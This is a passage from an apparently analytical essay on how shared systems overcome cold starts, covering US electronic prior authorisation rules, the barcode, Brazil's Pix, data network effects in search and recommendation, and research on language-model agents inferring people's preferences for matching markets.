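In 2024 CMS made a rule for insurers that sell plans through Medicare, Medicaid, the children's insurance programme and the federal insurance marketplace. The rule and its successors, which CMS's *Electronic Prior Authorization* sets side by side, have the following main provisions:

- From 2026, insurers must give a specific reason when they refuse a request. Most must also decide urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven days.
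- In 2027, starting on 1 January for most of them, insurers must run an application programming interface, or API, through which a doctor's software can send requests and receive decisions.
- Under a rule that CMS proposed in April 2026, the same insurers would have to handle requests for drugs electronically by 1 October 2027.
- The April proposal would also replace the old HIPAA format with FHIR, a newer standard for exchanging health data.

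Part of the April proposal is already final. ONC (2026), the federal office for health technology, adopted some of the technical standards in July.

Doctors have no matching duty to use the APIs, but hospitals will in effect have one, because Medicare scores them on how they use electronic records. According to WEDI, an industry body that advises the federal health department, hospitals will earn bonus points in 2027 for sending at least some prior authorisations through the APIs, and doing so will become compulsory in 2028.

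Six weeks before the January deadline for electronic prior authorization, only one insurer in ten was fully ready, according to a WEDI survey that TechTarget's *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* (2026) summarises. Nearly two-thirds were at least halfway there, and 17% had not begun. Fewer than a tenth of providers had finished preparing, and 7% did not plan to take part. Yet nearly three-quarters of providers thought it very or extremely important that insurers take part. WEDI's surveys can be small. Becker's *Where do healthcare leaders stand with APIs* reports that a round in February 2026 had 86 responses, 5% of them (about four) from providers.

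### The barcode

The barcode is a simple shared record, since every shop that sells a particular tin of soup relies on the same number for it. US food manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers designed the Universal Product Code in the early 1970s without government oversight. Equipment makers were already working with grocery chains on scanners, but according to the Richmond Fed they lacked a standard product code.

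*Upstream, Downstream* (Basker and Simcoe, 2020) describes a shared product code that could have failed for Grudin's reason. Its designers expected suppliers to bear significant costs and retailers to get most of the benefit. Each supplier paid a one-time fee for a company number, from a couple of hundred dollars to more than $10,000 depending on its revenue. It also had to redesign its labels and sometimes buy better printing equipment. Suppliers took part anyway, at least partly because they feared that each large grocery chain would otherwise impose its own incompatible symbol.

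Shops were slower to join than manufacturers. The council in charge thought the system needed barcodes on 75% of grocery labels and scanners in 8,000 supermarkets. By mid-1975, half the goods in a supermarket, by volume, carried the code, but only thirty stores were scanning it at the checkout. A year later, 4,412 manufacturers had registered and there were 78 scanner installations. Much of the difference was due to cost, because one registration covered up to 100,000 products, while a scanning system for a large supermarket cost about $300,000 in 1982 dollars.

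By 1980 more than 90% of grocery products had barcodes, and scanners began to spread faster around 1981. In 1984 about 10,000 stores had them, which was more than the council's target but only 8% of American grocery stores. Small shops had less to gain from scanners, so the share of groceries scanned was probably much higher. Big general retailers extended barcodes beyond food. Kmart required clothing suppliers to barcode every item from 1983, and Walmart did the same from 1987.

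Basker and Simcoe tested whether this was a true network effect by matching registrations to census records of about 779,000 manufacturing firms from 1975 to 1992. They checked whether a firm was more likely to register when firms in other industries that sold through the same kinds of shop had registered. A typical rise in those firms' registrations raised a firm's chance of registering in a given year from 0.34% to 0.67%.

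The effect could instead reflect firms copying one another or an industry organising a joint effort. It remained, though about 30% smaller, after Basker and Simcoe allowed for fixed differences between industries and for industry growth. Registrations by a firm's geographical neighbours made no difference, which counts against plain imitation. The main weakness is that data on scanners outside the grocery trade are missing, so they infer shops' use of scanners from what suppliers did.

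Suppliers gained more than the designers had expected. A manufacturer's employment rose by about 10% in the year it registered and by another 10% over the next two years. Basker and Simcoe do not attribute all of this growth to the barcode. Some firms probably registered because they already expected to grow, and some took business from competitors that had no barcodes.

### Pix

Brazil's central bank launched Pix, a system for instant payments between bank accounts, in November 2020, about two years after it began planning with the industry. It built and runs the central system itself. It required every bank and payment company with more than 500,000 active customer accounts to take part, and hundreds of smaller institutions joined by choice.

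A user of Pix, Brazil's payment system, chooses a "key", such as a phone number, an email address or a tax number, and anyone who knows the key can send money to the user's account at any hour. Pix is free for individuals. According to the Bank for International Settlements, about two-thirds of Brazilian adults had sent or received a Pix payment by February 2022, 15 months after the system launched. By comparison, the barcode took about ten years to reach 8% of American grocery stores.

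Compulsion explains how Pix could start with most of the country's bank customers within reach, but not why they used it, since nobody had to send a payment. Low fees helped, and so probably did the pandemic, which gave people a reason to avoid cash and pushed many of them towards digital accounts. Pix also needed hardly any new information, because the banks already did the hard part of the record-keeping for their own purposes, identifying their customers and keeping every balance up to date.

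### Comparing the six

| | Who paid | Who gained | Input needed | Who could compel others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TradeLens | Maersk and IBM; members, to connect | Mainly cargo owners | Constant data from everyone who handled a container | Nobody | Closure announced after about four years |
| Google Health | Google; users, in time | Users | A personal medical history, imported and kept current | Nobody | Closed after under four years |
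| Regional health exchanges | Federal government, then members | Patients and their next doctors | Hospital records in a common format | In general, nobody | From 119 to 106 in two years; half viable |
| Electronic prior authorisation | Insurers and doctors | Insurers, doctors and patients | Medical evidence for each request | Federal government, over many insurers and, from 2028, hospitals | 40% fully electronic |
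| Barcode | Suppliers, for labels; shops, for scanners | Shops, and suppliers that grew | One number per product | Large retailers, over suppliers | On over 90% of grocery products by 1980; in 8% of grocery stores by 1984 |
| Pix | Central bank and the banks | People and shops | One key per account | Central bank, over large institutions | Two-thirds of adults in 15 months |

Both successes had somebody who could compel others to join, and none of the three failures did. But both successes also needed very little input. A soup company has to number each product only once, while a hospital's records change every day. The table covers only six cases, chosen because they are well known, so it cannot separate the effect of compulsion from the effect of needing little input.

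Electronic prior authorisation is a useful test case because it combines compulsion with input that is hard to provide. The new rules are too recent to judge, so the best evidence will come from the shares of transactions done electronically that CAQH reports after 2027. If the share for prior authorisation stays near 40% while insurers meet their deadlines, the difficulty of the input will look more important than compulsion. A rapid climb towards the 98% share for claims would suggest that compulsion matters more.

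The barcode also shows that a shared record can begin without compulsion. Food companies had put barcodes on most grocery products before Kmart or Walmart required them. But the threat of many rival symbols had pushed the companies to cooperate, and their system still took about ten years to pass its target for scanners. Retailers' later demands spread barcodes to clothing.

Whether someone joins seems to depend on how joining compares with the alternative, rather than on how much of the burden they bear. Suppliers accepted a barcode that its designers expected to favour retailers, because a supplier without one risked losing Walmart's business. Google Health failed although the patients who did the typing stood to benefit, because a patient who ignored it lost almost nothing.

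### What a mandate costs and when it fails

A mandate shifts the cost of a cold start onto the organisations it binds. CMS estimated that its 2024 rule would cost insurers $182 million in the first year and up to $1.6 billion over ten years. That is probably too low, since 62% of the insurers in WEDI's survey had spent more than they expected and none had spent less. CAQH estimates that automating more of American medical administration could save another $18.7 billion a year. If prior authorisation accounted for even a tenth of that, one year's savings would exceed CMS's upper estimate for the decade. But some of the savings will go to doctors, while insurers pay for their own systems.

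Governments can share the cost. States that run Medicaid directly can recover half their spending on the requirements from the federal government, and sometimes 90% of the cost of building systems and 75% of the cost of running them (CMS, *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act; Interoperability Standards*, 2026). Subsidies alone have limits. Grants lasted long enough to open the regional exchanges, but half of the surviving ones could not support themselves afterwards. In the earlier model, a temporary push works only if members would choose to stay once it ends.

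Private mandates also have costs. Walmart did not have to pay for its suppliers' labels, and a small clothing maker that couldn't afford them could lose Walmart as a customer. Some of the growth that Basker and Simcoe found among firms with barcodes was probably business that firms without them had lost.

A mandate also ties people to the standard it specifies. The HIPAA format for prior authorisation remained the legal standard long after better technology existed, even though few plans used it. Healthcare Finance News reported in 2024 that, to let insurers stop using the old format, the government had to announce that it would not enforce it against organisations that built their new connections entirely on FHIR. Brazil's central bank avoided some of this problem because it runs the system and can update it for everyone.

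The HIPAA format also shows how a mandate can fail by regulating the wrong thing. It specified what an electronic request must look like but did not require anybody to send one. The 2024 rule goes further, but only for insurers. A doctor who finds the new connection awkward can keep faxing, so the insurer must run both systems. The hospital requirement for 2028 closes part of this gap, but a small practice can still stay out.

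Insurers could also comply without achieving much. In the CAQH survey, 57% of medical plans said their main reason for working on data exchange was to meet federal requirements. Such a plan may build a connection that passes inspection but is too clumsy for doctors to use. CMS seems aware of the risk, because its April 2026 proposal would require insurers to report how much their APIs are used, starting in 2028.

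Voluntary pledges are a weaker substitute for a mandate. In June 2025, 58 insurers pledged to make prior authorisation simpler and more electronic. A year later, some chose not to sign an update to the pledge, according to *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (Sausser and Rayasam, 2026). The insurers' associations have still gone further than the federal rules, which don't cover many American insurance plans. *AHIP's Jeanette Thornton on Prior Authorization Reform, Midterms* (Thornton, 2026) describes a commitment by AHIP, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association and participating plans to a standard way of submitting electronic requests for most medical services. The plans will adopt it on a rolling basis from January 2027, the same month as the federal deadline, so it will be hard to tell how many would have done so without the deadline.

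## Data network effects: when a learning system needs users to become good

A service that predicts traffic or recommends music improves by recording what people do with it, so it has nothing to learn from until somebody uses it. It can therefore stall at the start even if its users never interact with one another. A government can order insurers to open a connection because they already hold the information it will carry, but no order can supply data that a product has yet to collect from its own use.

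### Whose data improves whose product

Gregory, Henfridsson and colleagues write in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence and Data Network Effects* that a platform has data network effects if it becomes more valuable to each user the more it learns from the data it collects on users. In an ordinary network effect, people gain from dealing with other users or with the businesses that those users attract. In a data network effect, they gain from other users through software that learns from those users' data. A driver who avoids a traffic jam thanks to Google Maps, for example, benefits from the movements of other drivers without ever dealing with them.

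Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, define network effects more narrowly. Google Maps learns across users, since each driver's trip improves the forecast for everyone else. Google's Nest thermostat learns the habits of one household, and could do so even if no other household owned one. A family that has had a Nest for three winters has a reason to keep it, because a new thermostat would have to learn the family's habits from scratch. This is a switching cost that grows the longer the family keeps the Nest, not a network effect. By this test, one of Gregory and colleagues' examples, Google tailoring its search engine to people as it learns about them, is only partly a network effect. Whatever Google learns from a person's own searches would still help that person if everybody else left.

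Economies of scale, like those of the industrial bakery, lower a firm's costs. Learning from data improves the product, so customers will pay more for it or use it more. Big search engines benefit from both, so it is hard to tell from their size alone how much the data contributes.

In Hagiu and Wright's model, a product's value to a customer is

s + f(N)

where s is what the product is worth with no data at all, and f(N) is the improvement from N past periods of sales, up to some limit. N counts past customers, including those who have gone. Suppose a service gains 100 users a month and each of them leaves after a month. A telephone network like that would have 100 members for ever. A learning service would have 1,200 user-months of data after a year, and could be much better than when it opened. The collapse in the earlier model of a thousand firms, where each departure made membership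 worth less to those who remained, is less of a danger here because people leave their data behind.

This advantage has limits. Old data goes stale, and *Overcoming the Cold-Start Problem*, from the Stockholm School of Economics, lists a continuous need for new data among the features of such systems. The system also needs people willing to use its early version. If s is too low, nobody uses it and N stays at zero.

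An ordinary network is hard to start because customers need to guess what other customers will do. Hagiu and Wright also argue that customers don't need to guess if a firm learns only across users and improves its product only between one purchase and the next, because each customer can compare today's quality and price. Guessing matters if the product improves while people are still using it, or if the firm learns both across users and about each user. In the second case, a person who has used a product for a while will find it hard to leave, so she wants to choose the one that others will choose too. Hagiu and Wright think Google's search engine probably has a network effect for this reason, although anyone can switch to Bing for free. But in a later article, *Data-enabled learning*, they judge that data network effects, where they exist at all, are usually weaker than ordinary ones and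 less likely to lock customers in.

### A new song and a new listener

Recommendation services have the best-known version of this cold start. If Dora has played songs A and B to the end, and Emil has played A, B and C, the service detects the overlap and offers C to Dora. The method doesn't use any information about how the songs sound, so it also works for books and films. But it can't recommend a song that nobody has played yet, or recommend anything to a new listener who hasn't played any songs.

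A new listener on a music service can get better recommendations for herself by playing a few songs. With a new song, strangers have to listen before the service can predict who would like it, and some of them will spend three minutes on a song they don't enjoy. The benefit goes to later listeners and to the musician. Grudin found the same split between those who do the work and those who benefit in office software, although here the people doing the work may not notice.

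A large service can share that burden among more listeners. If 1,000 new songs arrive each day and each needs 200 trial plays, the service needs 200,000 trial plays a day. That is one for every five people if the service has a million listeners, but twenty per person if it has 10,000. At twenty a day, most listeners would probably leave.

Services have several ways around the problem. They can offer newcomers whatever is popular, which is safe but not very personal. They can ask people to pick their favourite artists when they sign up, which brings back the form-filling that many people avoid. Or they can use descriptions, such as genre, tempo and singer, to recommend a new song to people who liked similar ones. A language model makes descriptions much more useful because it can work from a review, or from a listener's request for something like the records her father played in the car but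 slower, even when neither the song nor the listener has a history. The match can still be wrong, because listeners may love one song and ignore another with the same description, and the service can only learn this from their responses.

### Why early data matters most

Some errors would remain however much data a firm had, because people are unpredictable. The rest is avoidable error, and in many statistical problems it falls with the square root of the number of observations. If it is 100 with a single observation, then with n observations it is

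100 / √n

If a system's error is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of records, each doubling of the data cuts the error by about 29%, and halving the error takes four times as much data. An error of 100 with one record falls to 10 with 100 records, 1 with 10,000 and 0.1 with 1 million.

A firm with a million records therefore has a tenth of the avoidable error of a firm with 10,000, yet the difference is just 0.9 points on a scale that began at 100. Listeners wouldn't notice that difference in a list of songs, but in lending or driving it might decide which firm survives.

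The n in the formula counts only the records relevant to the question. A music service may hold a billion plays in total but just three of a particular song. The rest help with that song to the extent that the service can apply what it has learned from other songs. How far it can do so is the main point on which firms and researchers disagree about the value of size.

### What a pretrained model adds

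A developer trains a pretrained model on a large, general collection of text or other data before anyone adapts it to a particular task. The firm that uses it starts with something close to what statisticians call a prior, a guess from before the firm's own data arrives. They can express how much trust the guess deserves as a number of observations, m, that it is worth. The combined estimate is then

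(m × prior guess + n × average of the data) / (m + n)

Suppose a model predicts that a new film will average 3.5 stars, and this prediction counts as much as ten ratings. If three people then rate the film five stars, the estimate rises to (10 × 3.5 + 3 × 5) / 13, or about 3.8 stars. The average of the three ratings alone would be 5.

The avoidable error becomes 100 / √(m + n). With a prior worth 10,000 observations, the figures are:

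| A firm's own records | Avoidable error without the model | Avoidable error with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No basis for an estimate | 1.00 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With a shared model, a newcomer with no records performs as well as a firm with 10,000 records did without it. A firm with a million records gains almost nothing from the same model, and its lead over a newcomer with 100 records shrinks from 9.9 points to 0.9. The newcomer's first hundred records now add almost nothing either, so early users no longer give a firm much of a lead over the next one to start.

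The result depends on m, the number of observations the prior is worth, and 10,000 is a high value. A prior is worth (σ/τ)² observations, where σ is the typical scatter of one observation and τ is the typical error of the guess. If individual ratings of a film scatter by about one star and the model's guess is usually off by half a star, the guess is worth four ratings. To be worth 10,000, it would usually have to be within a hundredth of a star. A general model may well be that precise about patterns that are very common in its training data, such as which words mean the same thing, but it is unlikely to be that precise about one new film or one customer.

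### What Amazon and the search engines found

Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, used Amazon's retail data to test whether sales forecasts improve with the number of products, N, and the number of periods a product has been on sale, T. Theory predicts that the relative error falls in line with 1/√N + 1/√T, so going from 100 to 400 products, with 100 weeks of sales history, should cut it by a quarter. Forecasts improved as a product's history grew, but having more products made essentially no difference.

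This counts against the idea that a seller forecasts better simply because it sells an enormous range of products. It also means that a new product has a cold start even at Amazon. The result comes from one company and one task, and forecasting sales is a different problem from working out what a person wants from a two-word search.

Most of the other evidence is about search engines, which record what people type and which results they click. Studies usually measure quality by the click-through rate, often the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result. Using Yahoo! data, Schäfer and Sapi found in *Learning from Data and Network Effects* (2020) that results for a keyword improved as more people searched for it. Their *Complementarities in learning from data* (2023) adds that learning across users is more efficient when there is more data on each user. *The Effect of Big Data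 on Recommendation Quality* (2018), which they wrote with Szabolcs Lorincz, had found that personal information greatly speeds up learning. So a firm with long histories of its users may get more out of each extra search than a newcomer does.

The Yahoo! figures are observational, and popular keywords may differ from rare ones in other ways. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, ran an experiment that avoids this problem. In April 2020, Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich, kept its algorithm fixed and produced results for the same 5,000 queries using twelve different amounts of data, from all of its records of past clicks down to a thousandth of them. People who did not know which search engine the results came from then rated them for 493 of the queries, comparing Cliqz at five of those data levels with Google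 and Bing.

| Type of query | Share of distinct queries | Average searches a week per query | Share of traffic | Effect of more data on Cliqz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 5% | 3.2 to 72.1 | About 26% | Levels off at about a fifth of its data |
| Rare | 95% | 1.0 to 1.2 | 74% | Still improving with all of its data |

For popular queries, the raters found Cliqz's results about as good as Google's. For rare queries, Cliqz's results were clearly worse, while Google's quality fell only slightly. With a good algorithm but few users, Cliqz could answer common queries, but most of its traffic came from rare ones. Shortly after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

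Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative, because Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller data sets and because they removed data evenly, without the random noise that a small sample would have. But they rounded the reduced click counts down, so a link with a single past click dropped to zero at every data level below 100%. A search engine with half the users would have kept about half of those single clicks. Rare queries have many low counts, so the experiment may exaggerate how much results for those queries worsen with less data.

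#### Better results may not bring more users

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used Bing's logs to estimate the value of data. They took 43,991 search terms that had not appeared in the previous year and followed each for a year as searches accumulated. People who search for a news event on its first day behave differently from those who look it up a month later, so Allcott and colleagues counted only the improvement that came from Bing changing its top result. Going from one search to 5,000 raised the click-through rate by 6.1 percentage points, compared with three to five points in Schäfer and Sapi's work. That increase is about twelve doublings, so each doubling added roughly half a point on average.

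This curve is less steep at the start than the square-root rule and flattens more slowly. Each doubling in the Bing logs adds about the same amount, rather than less than the one before, as it would under the rule. Even so, Allcott and colleagues estimate that having all of Google's click data would raise Bing's click-through rate only from 23.5% to 24.8%.

For a data network effect to reinforce itself, better results must also attract more users. The same researchers tested this in a field experiment with 2,354 people who searched the web on desktop computers. They offered some Google users $10 to switch to Bing for two weeks, and 58% accepted. For some who accepted, a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results, which made them plainly less relevant. These users rated Bing lower, but their use of it fell by only 3.4 percentage points, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule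 out no effect or a fall of about nine points.

Allcott and colleagues then simulated the full loop, in which more users bring more data, which improves results and attracts more users. The loop added only about 1% to the effect of the policies they examined. If each round of growth sets off another round g times as large, the total effect is 1/(1 − g) times the original, so an extra 1% implies that g is about 0.01. A loop needs a g above 1 to have a critical mass. Making Google share its data left its market share at 88.9%.

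Google kept its advantage mostly because its users were in the habit of using it and had never tried Bing. Of the users who were paid $10 to switch to Bing for two weeks, 33% chose to stay afterward, and most of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected. In the model, removing users' inertia and mistaken beliefs would raise Bing's share from 11% to 24%.

Klein and colleagues, by contrast, think a duty on large search engines to share data is necessary for more competition, though probably not enough. The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than the policy advice. Cliqz had so little data that it was still on the steep part of the curve for most of its traffic, whereas Bing was already far along it. Klein and colleagues also measured quality by raters' judgments and did not test whether users would switch search engines. In a trial in China that they summarise, a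 smaller search engine lost access to the market leader's suggestions for completing a query, and clicks on its own suggestions fell by 4.6%. That is a clear loss of quality, but the trial does not show how many users would leave.

Allcott and colleagues call their estimates of the value of data more speculative than the rest of their work. The estimates cover only new queries, and the experiment left out phones. Requiring firms to share data could also weaken competition, an effect neither team measured. In Hagiu and Wright's model, firms that expect to have to share their data may compete less hard for customers because winning them brings less of an advantage.

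### How much of the cold start is left

On an optimistic reading, general models have removed much of this problem. The search evidence gives this view some support, because Cliqz fell behind on rare queries, where a pretrained model should help most. A query that one person types each week has almost no click data, but it consists of ordinary words that appear in millions of other sentences in a language model's training data. Cliqz's algorithm already used clicks from similar queries, so part of this gain was available before pretrained models. Klein and colleagues suggest that when Bing added a version of ChatGPT in February 2023, it may have been competing through a better algorithm rather than through more data.

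None of the measurements above reflects that change, because the Cliqz experiment took place in 2020 and the Bing logs end in January 2023, a month before the language model arrived. The measurements show how much clicks helped search engines that had to learn mainly from clicks, which is probably more than clicks help now.

The pessimistic reading is that the cold start has moved to information a general model cannot have, such as a firm's private records or people's reactions to a product in use. Amazon's forecasts fit this reading well because they improved with the particular product's sales history, which public text cannot provide for a product that has just gone on sale. The Yahoo! findings on personal data also support it.

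The plywood purchase shows how much private data can matter. Suppose an agent has to forecast how many sheets a workshop will need in spring. The answer depends partly on general matters, such as timber prices and the building season, and partly on the owner's order book. Each part has an avoidable error of 100/√n after n records, so with 25 records each error is 20. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is √(20² + 20²), or 28.3. A pretrained model worth 10,000 records on the general part reduces that part's error to 1 and the total to √(1² + 20²), or 20.0. This is a 29% cut, about the same as the agent would get by doubling its 25 records to 50. A perfect model of the timber trade would do almost no better, because nearly all the remaining error comes from the agent's limited data on the order book.

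The right reading therefore depends on the task. Writing a program for the choir's subscriptions takes mostly general knowledge, and a pretrained model has nearly all of it on the first day, but predicting which members will pay late requires the treasurer's records. Firms often struggle to give a model this kind of context, even when they own it.

However, the treasurer can hand over her records without asking another organisation, while the agent buying plywood still needs eight owners to open their order books. Feedback from use falls between these cases, because a firm can collect it alone but only if its first version is good enough for strangers to try. A pretrained model helps most with that first version.

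## Whether language models make it cheaper to take part

Older software, from INTERNIST-1 to office calendars, required people to enter information in the program's terms. A language model can work from an ordinary sentence, which could spare people much of the typing and translating that kept them away from shared systems.

Finding prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them take human labour. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to do this work at very low cost (*The Coasean Singularity?*, 2025). An agent can ask many suppliers for quotes at once. It can also start negotiating in January 2026 for a summer rental in 2027, because its time costs almost nothing. Deals that were not worth the trouble before might then become worthwhile.

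Shahidi and colleagues also think that agents could make demanding market designs practical. Deferred acceptance produces stable matches but requires participants to rank all their options. The researchers argue that this is why the freelance marketplace Upwork and the dating app Tinder use much simpler recommendation systems, which show everybody the same "best" options. An agent that had read a paragraph about someone's tastes could rank thousands of options for them.

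### What people can say and what agents infer

An agent needs an accurate account of what its owner wants, and Shahidi and colleagues give two reasons why it may not have one. The first is limits of articulation: people cannot state all their preferences fully or consistently, and nobody would rank the whole Netflix catalogue, for example. The second is limits of synthesis: agents may misinterpret what a person has said. Better models should reduce misinterpretation, and the models of late 2026 are far ahead of those in the 2025 experiments. They help less with articulation, since a model cannot work from a preference that its owner has not formed or expressed.

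Both problems grow with the number of things a person cares about, which economists call the dimensions of a preference. A home seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, so an agent has one trade-off to learn. A buyer may care about the commute, schools, safety, layout, age, style and resale value. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect the number of dimensions to be a key predictor of where people adopt agents.

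That prediction is in tension with another of theirs. They expect agents to catch on first where people already use brokers or large matching platforms, as in home buying, dating and job search, which all have many dimensions. *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, Rothschild's published reply to their chapter, distinguishes agents that assist with a task from agents that complete the transaction. This distinction may resolve the tension, since a buyer might let an agent search 500 houses long before she let it buy one.

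The plywood purchase has only three dimensions: the number of sheets, the price and the dates. If only the number of dimensions mattered, the eight workshops should be among the first to use agents.

### Reading what people already write

Suppose a tile maker emails a freight broker, "Two loads to Memphis on Thursday, same as last time." The broker's software needs a pickup address, a weight and a type of trailer. A language model can take the destination and date from the email, look up the rest in the previous order, and request only the details that are still missing. The tile maker keeps writing emails as before and may not notice any change.

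Only the broker has to adopt anything here, so software that reads free text can let one party automate work that would otherwise need several to adopt a new system. An insurer whose software could reliably read faxed requests and the attached doctor's notes would no longer have to wait for thousands of practices to connect to its systems. This should work best where the message already contains the necessary information and that information is simple, as it was for Convoy's truckloads.

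Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, tested whether a language model could work out people's preferences from a short description. They recruited 781 workers on Prolific, a site for paid online studies. Each wrote guidance for an imaginary friend who would pick tasks for them. One ruled out anything that needed a microphone, and another avoided tasks about animals after an upsetting study. The workers then ranked 50 tasks.

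Most people did not finish the ranking properly. A full sort would take nearly two hours at 30 seconds a comparison, but in the nine examples that Rusak and colleagues show, people spent between 4 and 23 minutes. They moved their favourites to the top and left much of the rest in its original random order. Turning the starting list into the final one would take 19 moves on average, compared with about 39 for a full sort. MBA students did the same, though to a lesser extent, when they ranked 31 company projects, one of which they would work on for a semester.

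The language model turned each description into task scores between 0 and 1. A task scored 0.7 if the model estimated that the worker would be equally happy with that task or with a 70% chance of their favourite and a 30% chance of their least favourite. The resulting rankings agreed with the workers' own far better than chance, and most closely for those who had put the most effort into ranking.

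Two days later, 704 of the workers returned and chose between up to three tasks, without knowing how Rusak and colleagues had picked them. One came from the workers' own rankings, with people taking turns in random order. Another came from using the model's scores in a simulated market where people spend pretend money on chances of getting a task. The third was the task the worker had applied for, if they had won it. When workers wanted different tasks, about 45% chose the one they had applied for, 35% the one from the rankings and 20% the AI-based one. When many wanted the same tasks, the AI-based share rose substantially, but the task from the rankings was still the most popular.

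Rusak and colleagues conclude that people prefer AI-based matches to simpler alternatives when competition is heavy. The choices people made support a weaker claim, that a paragraph describing a worker's preferences can do nearly as well as a ranking in those conditions. The researchers also helped the model by telling it each worker's top-ranked task. The AI-based matches differed from the alternatives in both allocation method and source of preferences, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Still, a paragraph takes less effort than ranking 50 tasks, and the model can apply it to new tasks without asking the worker again.

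### Asking people questions

An interview could help people say what they want, because they often discover it while answering. Rothschild thinks that when an agent fails to infer someone's preferences, it is often because those preferences are vague or changing, and that the agent may be most useful in helping the person work out what they want.

A simulated marketplace on the blog Strange Loop Canon gives less reason for optimism. Matches improved when a model read customers' free text instead of a standard form, but most of the gain came from extracting more information from messy text, and follow-up questions added little. However, the simulated customers had definite preferences over six attributes, so they had less to learn through conversation about what they wanted than a real person choosing a house would.

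In the largest test of AI interviewing, *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between them. Human recruiters decided whom to hire, using the interviews and a standardised test. Interviews by the AI led to 12% more job offers, contrary to what professional recruiters had forecast. An AI interviewer can evidently draw out information that people use to make decisions. But applicants still had to sit through an interview and a test, so the AI mainly saved work for the recruiters. The firm could also adopt it without any other firm's agreement.

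An agent can also question a seller. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026), a theory paper largely from Microsoft Research, uses the example of an agent that asks a caterer whether a menu can suit a guest whose diet the listing does not mention. But customers learn about taste and reliability only by experience. If the first few are disappointed, later ones may stay away and never find out that the caterer was merely unlucky. A new caterer therefore has much the same problem as a new song on a music service, even if asking questions is easy.

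Some people stay away because AI is involved. In *AI-Enabled Job Markets*, a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, participation was about a quarter lower among those told that AI would do the matching than among those told that a human would, or told nothing about it. Their responses were consistent with their expectations about match quality, the information the AI would use and how many competitors it would bring in. A fall of that size could matter a great deal to a young network. In the earlier model of a thousand firms, starting with a quarter fewer members would have cut the successful network's initial share from 35% to 26%, below its critical mass.

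### Working from records

Inferring what people want from their records spares them from filling in a form, writing a paragraph or sitting for an interview. Shahidi and colleagues imagine a house-hunting assistant that notices a buyer keeps favouring homes with large windows near parks, and so learns a preference she has never mentioned. *Who are you?* describes how developers build AI stand-ins for particular people from such records, as well as from interviews and surveys.

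*Who are you?* (2026) also cites 19 preregistered studies by Peng and colleagues, which found that a model can match a population overall while getting individuals wrong. Suppose that 70 of 100 workshop owners prefer Tuesday deliveries and 30 prefer Friday. A system that assigned "Tuesday" to 70 owners at random and "Friday" to the rest would get the totals right, but on average it would be right about only 58 of the owners (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30). Assigning "Tuesday" to everyone would be right about 70. The totals might be enough for a market researcher, but an agent that books deliveries has to get each owner's preference right.

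### AI clones and the value of meeting two people

*Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025) compares searching for a partner among a vast number of imperfect AI clones with meeting a few people in person. The paper models a personality as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait, and a clone as a noisy copy of that point. In this model, some finite number of in-person meetings always gives a better expected match than a search through infinitely many clones. If there are enough traits, two meetings are sufficient.

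A simplified calculation, with its own assumptions, shows how this can happen. Let the squared distance between two strangers' personalities average 100, however many traits it is spread over. Every clone has a random error in each trait. With five traits, this error is as large as the real variation between people, and it stays the same size as traits are added. With k traits, an unlimited search through clones then leaves partners at an average squared distance of

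100 × k / (k + 5)

A smaller distance means a better match.

| Traits | Best match among unlimited clones | Better of two people met at random |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 71 |
| 20 | 80 | 85 |
| 100 | 95 | 93 |
| 400 | 99 | 97 |

At about 40 traits, meeting two people becomes a better method than using the clones. Neither method finds anyone very compatible at that point, but the clones are almost useless because their errors far outweigh the real differences.

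This result depends heavily on the quality of the clones. If the variance of their errors falls to a tenth, the crossover moves from about 40 traits to about 5,000. The result also assumes that extra traits divide up a fixed amount of difference between people. If each new trait added as much real difference as the last, with errors in the same proportion, the clones would stay at half the average distance and always do better. People can also combine the methods by using clones to draw up a shortlist and then meeting those people. Liang's model is a good reason to distrust a clone's final choice in marriage or hiring, but a weaker reason to reject its help with the search.

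### When taking part becomes too cheap

Agents may represent people well where preferences are simple, but Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, ask whether congestion could wipe out the gains even in those cases. Shahidi and colleagues similarly worry that if a tailored cover letter takes almost no effort to produce with AI, employers may receive so many that they struggle to pick out the right candidate.

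In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Emma Wiles and John Horton (2025) offered randomly chosen employers on an online labour market an AI-written first draft of their job post. These employers were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but the number of matches did not increase. The extra posts came from employers who were less serious about hiring, and the AI-drafted posts were more generic, so jobseekers wasted time on them.

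*More, but Worse*, an earlier draft by Wiles and Horton (2024), gives slightly different figures. Employers with the tool were 20% more likely to post, and their posts drew 5% more applications each but were 18% less likely to lead to a hire. If the totals for employers without the tool are set at 100, the totals for those with it are 120 for posts, 126 for applications and 98 for hires. Employers saved time on writing while jobseekers spent more time applying, the same unfair split that Grudin saw in office software.

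Jobseekers could once take a job post as a sign that the employer probably meant to hire, because writing it by hand took effort. eHarmony's long questionnaire worked in a similar way. When AI does the writing, users lose that signal and need another way to tell who is serious.

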